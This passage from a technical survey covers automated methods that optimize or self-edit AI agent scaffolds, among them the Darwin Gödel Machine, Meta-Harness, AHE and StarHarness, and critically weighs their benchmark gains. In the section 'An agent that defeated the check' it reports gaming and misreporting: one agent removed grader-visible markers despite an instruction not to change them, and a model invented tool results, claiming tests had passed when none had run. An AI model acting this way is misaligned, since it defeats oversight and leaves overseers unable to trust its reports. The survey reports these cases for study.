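In both Tau-Bench tests, the hand-designed agent beat all four competing automated methods. With GPT-5.4 on the returns test, the hand-designed agent scored 71.9 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for AHE and 87.5 percent for ADIAS. Automated design therefore did not reliably improve on a competent standard agent, even with a recent model.

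ADIAS used the most optimizer tokens of the methods in the table, but more tokens alone would not have produced its scores. The version without a list of failures used 7.7 million tokens on Tau-Bench returns and scored 65.6 percent. Another version, which kept the list but always edited the highest-scoring candidate, used 13.1 million tokens and scored 71.9 percent.

A larger concern is that ADIAS receives information that competing methods may not. Before the first round, it searches public sources for the benchmark's rules, common failures and promising agent mechanisms, excluding answers to test tasks. The descriptions of the competing methods mention no such search. Without this step, ADIAS's average on Tau-Bench returns, ALFWorld and TextCraft falls from 88.8 to 72.9. DGM-Hyperagents averages 68.3 on the same three, so about three-quarters of the 20-point lead disappears. Looking up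 what others know about a task is sensible for an optimizer, and a human developer would do it too, but the comparison then measures the value of that knowledge as well as the method for improving agent designs.

### Recombining two designs

GEPA's merge step combines prompts from different versions of one pipeline. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combines whole agent programs, whose structures may have little in common. It starts with five hand-designed agents. In each generation it picks two pairs of parents, favouring high scores, and the optimizer model writes one child from each pair that draws on both parents and adds something new. GRAFT then keeps the five best agents. The optimizer model receives each parent's code, its score, and up to three successful runs and six failed ones, but not the correct answers.

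In one example, the agent must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Both parents solve half of the puzzles, and one of them checks that the result equals 24. For the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, the answer 6 × 4 passes this check even though it leaves out 1 and 3. The parents' equal scores don't reveal this problem, but an optimizer model that is given the failed answer can keep the check and add another to make sure the agent uses every number once.

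With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both optimizer and target, GRAFT averaged 82.0 percent on six tests. SwarmAgentic, another population-based method, averaged 72.2, AFlow 71.5 and ADAS 67.1. Most of GRAFT's lead comes from one test of hard calculation questions, where it scored 96.5 percent and the next best method scored 67.2. On the other five tests, it led SwarmAgentic by an average of 3.3 points. ADAS had the lowest average in AFlow's own comparison, but here it beat AFlow on every test except MGSM.

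To measure what the sample runs contributed, Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the search without them. The runs raised the score only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent on ARC, but from 56.7 to 91.6 percent on MGSM. They link the MGSM gain to answers in a format the grader could not accept, which the new agents converted before submitting. The starting agents came from the published ADAS code, so similar faults may also have lowered the scores of the hand-designed baselines in the original ADAS experiment on MGSM, though neither paper tests this.

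A search on CRUXEval-I, which asks for an input that makes a Python function return a given output, followed the same pattern. The starting agents often found the right values but packed them into a single object, which caused an error when the function needed several. Successive generations added a count of the function's inputs, a rule against packing them together, and code that separated them. The final agent scored 68.0 percent on held-out problems, compared with 41.5 percent for the best hand-designed agent. Much of what a structural search finds may therefore be repairs to how the model's answers are passed to the grader, like the fix to the extraction rule in the small agent.

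The choice of optimizer model also changed which method scored higher. On CRUXEval-I with Qwen3.5-9B as the target, SwarmAgentic scored 62.0 percent and GRAFT 53.9 percent when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the agents. When gpt-oss-120b wrote them, GRAFT scored 60.2 percent and SwarmAgentic 46.4 percent, while ADAS fell from 51.6 to 24.2 percent, below the 33.6 percent of an agent that only reasons step by step.

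## Coding agents that rewrite the whole scaffold

Most of the methods described above fix in advance what the optimizer model reads before it proposes a change. OPRO shows it a list of past instructions with their scores, GEPA shows it the traces of three tasks, and Meta Agent Search shows it an archive of earlier designs. In 2026, several groups replaced these arrangements with a much simpler loop in which the optimizer is a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. A coding agent can search through files, run commands and edit programs, so it can choose which records to read, work out what went wrong and decide which part of the scaffold to change.

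### The Meta-Harness loop

Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, needs a set of tasks, a fixed target model, an optimizer and a number of rounds. The search then works as follows:

1. The program takes a few existing scaffolds as its starting population and creates an empty file store.
2. It runs each of these scaffolds on the search set and saves a folder with the code, the scores and the traces.
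3. In each round, the optimizer first looks through the store with ordinary commands for listing and searching files. It may open any file from any earlier candidate.
4. The optimizer writes one or more new scaffolds. It can edit an earlier one, combine several or start again from nothing.
5. The program checks that each new scaffold loads and responds to the calls that the test will make. This takes seconds and catches most of the candidates that would crash.
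6. The program runs the candidates that pass on the search set and adds their folders to the store.
7. After the last round, the program returns the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal scaffolds.

The frontier is useful when there is more than one goal. In a text classification experiment, one scaffold on the frontier averaged 40.1 percent and added about 5,400 characters to each prompt, while another averaged 48.6 percent and added about 45,500. A developer can choose between them based on their budget.

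Unlike AFlow and GEPA, the loop has no rule for choosing a parent. Lee and colleagues left such rules out on purpose, so that the search would improve whenever coding agents did. In the most demanding setting, their optimizer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, read a median of 82 files per round, of which 41 percent were earlier code and 40 percent were traces. Lee and colleagues believe this approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a great deal, but they base this on their own earlier attempts, not on a controlled comparison.

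People still have to write the optimizer's instructions, which cover where the files are, what it may not change and what to aim for. Lee and colleagues found that rewording these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They recommend a few short trial runs just to correct the instructions.

Other researchers soon reused the loop. *HERO* (2026) ran it as a baseline, with GPT-5 in Codex as the optimizer writing three candidates in each of 4 to 11 rounds. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) used it to compare the starting and final scaffolds when the target model had several attempts at each task.

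### What the traces contribute

Lee and colleagues repeated the text classification search with less information to find out which records the optimizer needs. In one version, the optimizer saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, and in another it also saw model-written summaries of the traces. They also ran four other search methods with the same optimizer and the same number of candidates. OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover both build on promising earlier programs. In "independent attempts", the optimizer writes every candidate from the seed without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy on the search set.

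| Search | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Independent attempts | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness, with summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness, with full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Without the traces, the loop's best candidate was worse than the best of the independent attempts, so a history of code and scores alone seems to help little. Summaries did not help either, perhaps because they left out details that would have explained failures. With the traces, even the median candidate beat the best candidate from any other search.

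The comparison matched the number of candidates but not how much the optimizer read, so part of the lead may come from more computation on each proposal. The best scores are also inflated because they are maximums, but the medians show the same gap.

### Classification and mathematics

In the classification tasks, the target model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives labelled examples one at a time, and the scaffold determines what to store and what to show the model when a new case arrives. In one dataset, the model must choose which of 215 criminal charges fits a case description. In the others, it must identify a disease from a list of symptoms, or the chemicals that react to form a given molecule.

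The selected scaffold averaged 48.6 percent on the test sets, compared with 40.9 percent for ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up notes from experience. It added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, compared with ACE's 50,800. About 70 percent of the lead came from the criminal-charge task, where the scaffold scored 45 percent and ACE scored 29. On the chemistry task, ACE was two points better. ACE was not a very strong baseline here, since putting all the labelled examples in the prompt scored 40.8 percent.

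The scaffold the search found begins its prompt with a list of all the labels. It then gives the most relevant stored example for each label, followed by pairs of very similar cases with different labels. A person could have thought of this, and nothing in it is specific to law or medicine. On nine classification datasets that the search had not used, the scaffold averaged 73.1 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for ACE.

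A task like this may not require a frontier coding agent. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports a comparable result from an 8-billion-parameter model trained both to edit the scaffold and to solve the tasks.

The mathematics experiment gave models access to more than 500,000 solved problems, and the search looked for a program to choose which of them to show alongside a new one. After 40 rounds and 109 candidates, it produced a program that sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and retrieves examples differently for each. For geometry, the program uses the closest matches in wording, while for combinatorics it removes near-duplicates and takes difficulty into account. The optimizer built this program by merging two earlier lines of candidates, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics.

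On 200 new olympiad-level problems, this program raised average accuracy across five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1 percent with no examples to 38.8 percent. Standard keyword retrieval reached 37.5 percent, and retrieving five examples by similarity of meaning reached 38.1, so the search added about one point to what an ordinary engineer would have tried first. The program helped all five models, while retrieval by meaning lowered the scores of two. Lee and colleagues call all five models "held-out", but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the program. Excluding that model would raise the average gain slightly.

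### Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and many teams compete to build the best scaffold for it. The search began from two human-built scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. The table compares the result with some of the human-built scaffolds on the public leaderboard.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
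| Claude Code | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 28.3 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 33.7 |
| Goose | not listed | 35.5 |
| Capy | 75.3 | not listed |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| ForgeCode | 81.8 | not listed |

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code, and suspect that it depends on unpublished parts. Even without ForgeCode, the table is stronger evidence for human engineering than for the search. With Opus 4.6, people had already gained almost 12 points by turning Terminus 2 into Terminus-KIRA, and the search added 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 89. With Haiku 4.5, the search added 3.9 points to Terminus-KIRA, and its scaffold finished about two tasks ahead of Goose.

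These small leads are also hard to trust because the search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that this is normal practice on the leaderboard and that the benchmark is too small to split. They checked the code, both manually and automatically, for text copied from particular tasks. Such checks can miss subtler overfitting, and later tests on held-out terminal tasks have been less encouraging.

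The search's main addition to Terminus-KIRA was about 80 lines of code that run before the agent starts. This code lists the machine's files, programming languages, installation tools and available memory in the first prompt. Agents otherwise tend to use their first two to four turns finding this out. The new scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, most of which need specialized software such as a chess engine or a biology library.

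### Separating two edits made together

The optimizer took seven rounds to reach this idea and, according to the log, used the records of its failures along the way. Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4 percent in this search, lower than its leaderboard score. The first candidate removed stray markers from the terminal output, which seemed to be confusing the target model, and added a way to break out of endless loops. The second kept these fixes and simplified how the agent confirms it has finished. Both used a rewritten prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9 and 57.8 percent.

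In the third round, the optimizer noted that the failed candidates shared the new prompt as well as the repairs. It guessed that the prompt's cleanup advice was leading the agent to delete files that the task still required. From the scores alone, the repairs would have seemed to be at fault. To test its guess, the optimizer went back to the original prompt and kept only the first candidate's repairs, and the score recovered to 63.3 percent.

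A careful engineer would separate two changes in the same way, but the evidence for the diagnosis is modest. A difference of five points is about four or five tasks, and an unchanged agent might have lost some of those by chance. The repairs also did not raise the score above 64.4 percent. The optimizer later found some support for the diagnosis in the records of a separate search, where telling the agent not to clean up had apparently raised the score by 18 points.

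Three more attempts to change the prompt or the control loop also failed. The optimizer then concluded that such changes were risky and that giving the agent more information without changing anything else would be safer. This led it to add the description of the machine, which produced the best candidate of the run.

### Edits with written predictions

Meta-Harness allows the optimizer to separate its edits in this way but does not require it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar check part of the procedure. Its method, AHE, is one that Jiang and colleagues compared with ADIAS. AHE can edit middleware (code that runs between the model's calls), among other parts. For every edit, the optimizer must record the evidence of a failure, its likely cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests shows whether the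 prediction was right, and the program undoes edits that did not work.

AHE started from a scaffold with a single tool for running commands. GPT-5.4 carried out the tasks, analyzed the traces and wrote the edits. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. Codex scored 71.9 percent with the same model, but did slightly better than AHE on the 30 hardest tasks. As in the Meta-Harness experiment, the search used the same 89 tasks as the final score.

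The optimizer's written predictions were much better at identifying which tasks its edits would fix than which they would harm. About 34 percent of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, and it had named 51 percent of all the tasks that improved. Random guesses would have achieved about 7 and 11 percent. Only 12 percent of the tasks it thought were at risk got worse, and it had named only 11 percent of those that did, about twice the rate of random guessing. An optimizer like this one can often explain why an edit should help, but it still needs a full test to find out what else the edit does.

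To see which parts of the final scaffold mattered, Lin and colleagues added each one alone to the starting scaffold. The memory file raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3 points. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points gained by the complete scaffold. Several parts make the agent check its work again before finishing, so together they waste turns on repeated checks.

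Lin and colleagues also tested the finished scaffold on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved only two more tasks than the starting scaffold (75.6 percent against 75.2 percent), but used 12 percent fewer tokens. Other models gained more when they used the scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2, including 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those tests show that the scaffold suits other models, but not that it works on new tasks, because they used the same 89 tasks it was developed on.

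### From single failures to general rules

A scaffold can also overfit if the optimizer adds a special repair for every failure it reads about. Hao and colleagues designed ReCreate to avoid this. Their optimizer inspects each stored run, including the files the agent left behind, and proposes an edit with a justification. The program collects these proposals from a batch of four tasks before changing the scaffold, and the optimizer then merges them into changes that should help across the whole domain.

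One such change addressed software tasks in which the agent saved its work in a way that left the final submission empty. The target model could already fix the software, but the scaffold didn't require it to check its submission. Adding an instruction to inspect the submission before finishing raised the success rate by more than 2 points.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimizer and GPT-5 mini as the target, ReCreate averaged 66.2 percent on 13 sets of tasks in programming, data science, mathematics and office work. The best competing method averaged 60.6 percent and ADAS 55.6. Each search used only about 20 tasks and left the rest for the final test, so these results are better evidence of general improvement than the Terminal-Bench scores. Applying edits without the merging step lowered the score by 2 to 3 points in the three domains where Hao and colleagues tried it. ReCreate cost 36 to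 82 percent less than ADAS because it learned more from each run and needed fewer runs. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as the optimizer, however, it failed to beat hand-designed agents in most domains.

Meta has used a similar process to develop a coding agent. In *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a "meta-agent" starts from the developers' short description of the assistant they want. It writes the configuration, tools and prompts, runs the resulting assistant on realistic test tasks and revises it until the scores level off.

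Much of the work went into details such as error messages. When the agent misquotes the line it is trying to replace in a file, a simple tool would report only that it found no match. The refined message includes the closest matching text, how it differs, the required format, and an instruction not to work around the problem by overwriting the file.

On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a demanding set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44 percent with simple tools and 51 percent with tools the meta-agent had refined. The simple tools had not been tuned, so the 7-point gain measures the value of tuning, not whether the meta-agent tunes better than a person would. On the full set of 731 tasks, the agent solved 59.0 percent with GPT-5.2, compared with the 56.0 percent OpenAI had reported with its own scaffold. That lead also reflects human design, because Meta's engineers built the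 underlying platform, including its systems for memory and for summarizing long conversations.

### Repairs for enterprise software

The largest gains are on business software tasks, where a model may never have seen the rules and tool formats. *StarHarness*, from the software company ServiceNow, reports results on three such benchmarks. In ITBench, the agent finds the cause of a fault in a cloud system. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, it updates the records of an IT help desk, and in AutomationBench, it does financial work across simulated applications.

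Before the search, StarHarness groups the tasks by how the default scaffold fails on them, for example by choosing the wrong tool or stopping too early. It then splits them into tasks the optimizer can read and hidden tasks used for selection, with a similar mix of failures in each set. Each edit must fix one failing task chosen by the optimizer before the program tests the edit on the selection tasks. The rules forbid edits that refer to particular tasks or include their answers.

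GPT-5.4 was both the target and the optimizer. The gains in the table are in percentage points, and "search tasks" includes the tasks used for selection.

| Benchmark | Default scaffold | Final scaffold | Gain on search tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3 | 43.7 | 22.0 | 15.1 |
| AutomationBench | 57.1 | 83.2 | 23.0 | 29.3 |

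The overall gains of 20 to 35 points include results on the tasks that guided the search, but the gains on held-out tasks are also large. Only 21 accepted edits produced these gains. Some repaired the tools, for instance by removing empty fields that the help desk's server would reject. Others stated conventions that the agent could not have guessed, such as reading "today" as the date in the simulation. The optimizer also wrote calculators for dates and sums, and a tool that ranks the likely causes of a fault. The final scaffolds cut the cost per task by 17 to 53 percent because the agent needed fewer turns.

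The scaffolds helped other models too. On ITBench, the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 79.4 percent with the final scaffold, while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 50.8 percent with the default one. Anyone who compared the models only in the default scaffold would have badly underestimated the cheaper one.

The apparent gain still depends on the starting point. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, Codex, a commercial scaffold, scored 41.7 percent without any search, only 2 points below the final scaffold. Codex already tidies up the tool descriptions it passes to the model, which prevents many of the same errors. Switching to Codex would therefore have produced most of the 20-point gain on that benchmark.

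### Legal work that the grader could not find

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) applied the Meta-Harness loop to legal tasks, such as reviewing a set of contracts and drafting a memo. Another model graded each document against a long list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 optimized the scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. The distinctive rule was that each candidate had to copy the best scaffold so far and add exactly one new mechanism, which made it easier to tell what caused a change in score.

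Few runs meet every criterion for a task, so the share of fully completed tasks is too erratic to guide a search. Hugging Face combined it with the share of individual criteria passed, *c*. With *a* for the share of runs that pass every criterion and *m* for the average number of tokens in millions, the score is

$$s = c + 0.5\,a - 0.005\,m$$

The search ran each of 24 tasks three times, so one lucky run that passes every criterion raises *a* by 1.4 points and *s* by only 0.7. A candidate had to improve *s* by at least one point to replace the current best. Averaging three runs reduced the noise in a scaffold's score to about 0.8 points, so the search could still occasionally accept a useless edit.

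On 100 held-out tasks, the share of criteria passed rose from 63.4 to 80.1 percent, and the share of tasks completed in full from 0 to 5 percent. Five completed tasks are too few for a reliable comparison with other models, but the gain in individual criteria is based on thousands of judgements. Each round of testing cost roughly $120 to $160, so the 22 rounds cost about $3,000.

The biggest single improvement, 6.4 points on the search tasks, came from code that puts finished documents where the grader looks for them. The grader reads only files with the exact name requested, in one folder, and DeepSeek often saved good work somewhere else. In another failure, the model wrote a long document in several pieces, and each piece overwrote the one before, so the grader saw only the ending. One candidate added code that reassembled the document from the record of the run, without the model writing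 any new text. In two such cases, the share of criteria passed rose from 46.5 to 92.1 percent and from 38.5 to 91.2 percent.

General-purpose scaffolds did much worse than the benchmark's starting scaffold. With the same model and grader, Pi passed 45.4 percent of the criteria, Goose 23.2 percent and mini-swe-agent 3.5 percent. Their scores were low largely because their runs timed out or did not produce the right kind of file.

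Hugging Face also tried a scaffold from partway through the search on two other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 14.4 points, but Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different developer, gained only 0.4. The scaffold's code for repairing badly formed tool calls stopped Nemotron's runs from crashing, but its written advice, which was tuned to DeepSeek, made Nemotron worse at tasks it could already do. By the end of the search, the remaining failures were different from the earlier ones. On one tax problem, DeepSeek still missed about 30 of 107 criteria in every run, mostly because its calculations lacked depth and its citations were imprecise.

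## Models that improve their own scaffold or another model's

In the legal experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 improved the scaffold of another company's model, while in StarHarness, GPT-5.4 improved its own scaffold. The implications of a successful search depend on how the model that improves the scaffold compares with the model that uses it.

If a model could improve its own scaffold well, anyone with access to it could start drawing out its unused ability on the day of its release, without help from another model. The improvements might also compound, because a model in a better scaffold may be better at improving scaffolds.

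If newer models are good at improving the scaffolds of older ones, an older model's best achievable score can keep rising even though its weights never change. A score measured at release would then go out of date whenever a model better at improving scaffolds appeared.

If a weaker model can improve a stronger one's scaffold, finding a good scaffold takes less ability than doing the tasks. A cheap open model could then help the strongest models perform better, and limiting access to the best optimizers would do little to slow the search for better scaffolds.

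### Programs that improve themselves

The idea of a self-improving program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why nobody can build one in practice. Even an apparently useful change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may not help, depending on the model's training and the task. Recent systems therefore test each change instead of proving that it will help.

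STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues (2024), begins with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Because this improver is also a program, it can rewrite its own code. It is scored on the quality of the programs it produces. Suppose it makes a set of scheduling programs 10 percent faster on average, and then writes a new version of itself that makes the same programs 15 percent faster. The new version replaces the old one and makes the next attempt at a better improver. One weakness is that an improver that is good at speeding up scheduling programs may not be good at rewriting itself.

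Robeyns and colleagues (2025) use a single agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, both to solve coding problems and to edit its own code, so a better tool for editing files should help it with both jobs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, adds an archive to this kind of self-editing. Its seed is a deliberately plain coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

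1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. It tests the most promising agents on 200.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

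The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the search from spending all its rounds on the current leader. In the main run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored below its parent.

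With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent's model, 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. This result is now of historical interest because GPT-5.4 solved 75.2 percent of the same benchmark's tasks in the 2026 AHE experiments, using a starting scaffold with one command tool.

The changes would be familiar to an engineer. The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose among them, so part of the gain came from using more computation per task.

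On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, the seed scored about 14 percent both on the 50 tasks used in the search and on the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, so about 7 of the 24 points gained did not carry over. The SWE-bench figure has no such check, and o1 could read the benchmark's private tests when it wrote its requests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no answers copied from those tests.

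### How much the self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The seed agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

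The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the seed agent made every edit, and by 11 more when the improved agents did the editing, so most of the gain did not depend on self-improvement. Always building on the best agent, instead of choosing from the archive, lowered the score by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues use this variant to represent the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

Three runs of the complete method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Its lead over the other versions is therefore probably not just luck, although the scores of those versions may have varied more from run to run.

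The share of new agents that can still edit code is a more direct sign of skill at self-editing. On SWE-bench, it was 51.3 percent in the complete search and 32.5 percent when the seed agent made every edit. It was also 32.5 percent when agents edited themselves but the search always continued from the latest one. Self-editing seems to help only if the search can go back to an earlier agent after a bad change.

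### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold put special markers around every real call in the log. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the grader counted that as an imitation. An agent earned one point for avoiding imitations, and could earn a second for using tools in every reply only if it had earned the first. The final score was the average over three tasks.

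One agent reached 1.67 with measures such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them, so the grader could not detect tool calls that the model might still invent.

The researchers had hidden the grading code from the agents, and they saw more cases of this kind when they did not. But the grader relied partly on markers that the agents' own code produced, so the agents could change those markers without touching the grader. A search that simply returned the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that defeated the check, but the researchers examined the edit and discovered the problem.

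### Making the improver editable

Several later systems build on the same idea. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) addresses two limits of the DGM. The DGM can edit its coding agent but not the step in which o1 decides what to improve. Its design also assumes that the tasks and the self-editing need the same skill. That assumption is reasonable for coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own program.

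In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes edits in one program, and let the search change both. The grading and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed. They ran each method five times on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks. The best possible score for paper review is 1.

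| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with the improver fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Complete DGM-H | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The starting scores of zero exaggerate the progress. The seed scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model could not judge papers. Part of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from another fix to how the agent passes answers to its grader. An existing human-built reviewer agent scored 0.63. DGM-H's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, though DGM-H needed no adaptation by hand. On Polyglot, DGM-H did about as well as the DGM, so making the improver editable brought no clear benefit in coding.

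The most interesting result is that the evolved improver was also useful on a new kind of task. Zhang and colleagues took agents from these runs and had them develop a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the improver held fixed, the median score rose from 0 to 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the seed's improver made no progress in the same number of rounds. Moving only the evolved improver to the new task gave a gain of 0.62, and moving only the evolved task-solving part gave 0.10. During the earlier runs, the improver had added a record of scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one note, it wrote that one version was accurate but rejected too many papers, and planned to combine it with a more balanced version.

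The evolved version's apparent advantage at improving agents shrank in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, agents that started from the evolved version reached 0.64 and those that started from the seed reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier runs may have given the search a head start without raising its final score, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

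### Writing a good update and benefiting from it

When one model updates another's scaffold and the score barely rises, the update may be poor or the second model may be using it badly. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing different optimizer and target models. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B served in both roles, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B served only as an optimizer.

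The target models worked in batches through SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (which tests tool use on real servers) and SkillsBench (which covers procedures from many fields). After each batch, the optimizer read the traces and edited the scaffold. On SWE-bench and SkillsBench it could edit only "skills", written procedures that the target can load when it needs them. On MCP-Atlas it could also edit prompts and memories. Each task was scored before the optimizer read its trace, so edits based on a task could not raise that task's score. The measured gains probably understate the benefit of the final scaffold, because the early tasks ran with few edits in place.

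With Δ(*f*, *e*) for the gain of target *f* when *e* writes the updates, the two abilities are

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal F^{*}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal F^{*}}\Delta(f,e),\qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E^{*}}\Delta(f,e)$$

The first is an optimizer's average effect on a fixed set of targets, 𝓕\*. The second is a target's largest gain from a fixed set of optimizers, 𝓔\*. Both sets consisted of Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

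Stronger models were not clearly better at writing updates. The best and worst optimizers were at most 3.1 points apart on each benchmark, and the ranking changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-235B was the best optimizer on SWE-bench, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus. In one task, Opus kept failing to filter the data for a certain type of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and either skill enabled Opus to complete the task.

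This is evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one, but the relation may not be as "flat" as Lin and colleagues describe it. A gap of 3 points is large when the gains are often below 4. The changing order suggests that much of the gap was noise, and these tests may be too small to detect a modest advantage for stronger optimizers. The optimizers also wrote only text, with the tools and control code fixed, and changing a whole program may require more skill. In the ReCreate experiments, for instance, scaffolds written by GPT-5 mini failed to beat hand-designed agents in most domains.

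The ability to benefit varied much more. The table gives each target's starting score in percent and its largest gain in percentage points.

| Target model | Start, SWE-bench | Start, MCP-Atlas | Start, SkillsBench | Gain, SWE-bench | Gain, MCP-Atlas | Gain, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
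| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling strength benefit most. They attribute the smaller gains of strong models to a ceiling, since those models already solve many of the tasks. This explanation fits the MCP-Atlas results well, where Opus gained about half as many points as GPT-OSS-120B but each closed roughly 9 or 10 percent of its gap to a perfect score. It does not fit the SkillsBench results, where Opus initially failed almost three-quarters of the tasks and still gained much less than Haiku. Qwen3-32B also gained as much as Opus on SkillsBench, which contradicts the claim that weak models benefit least.

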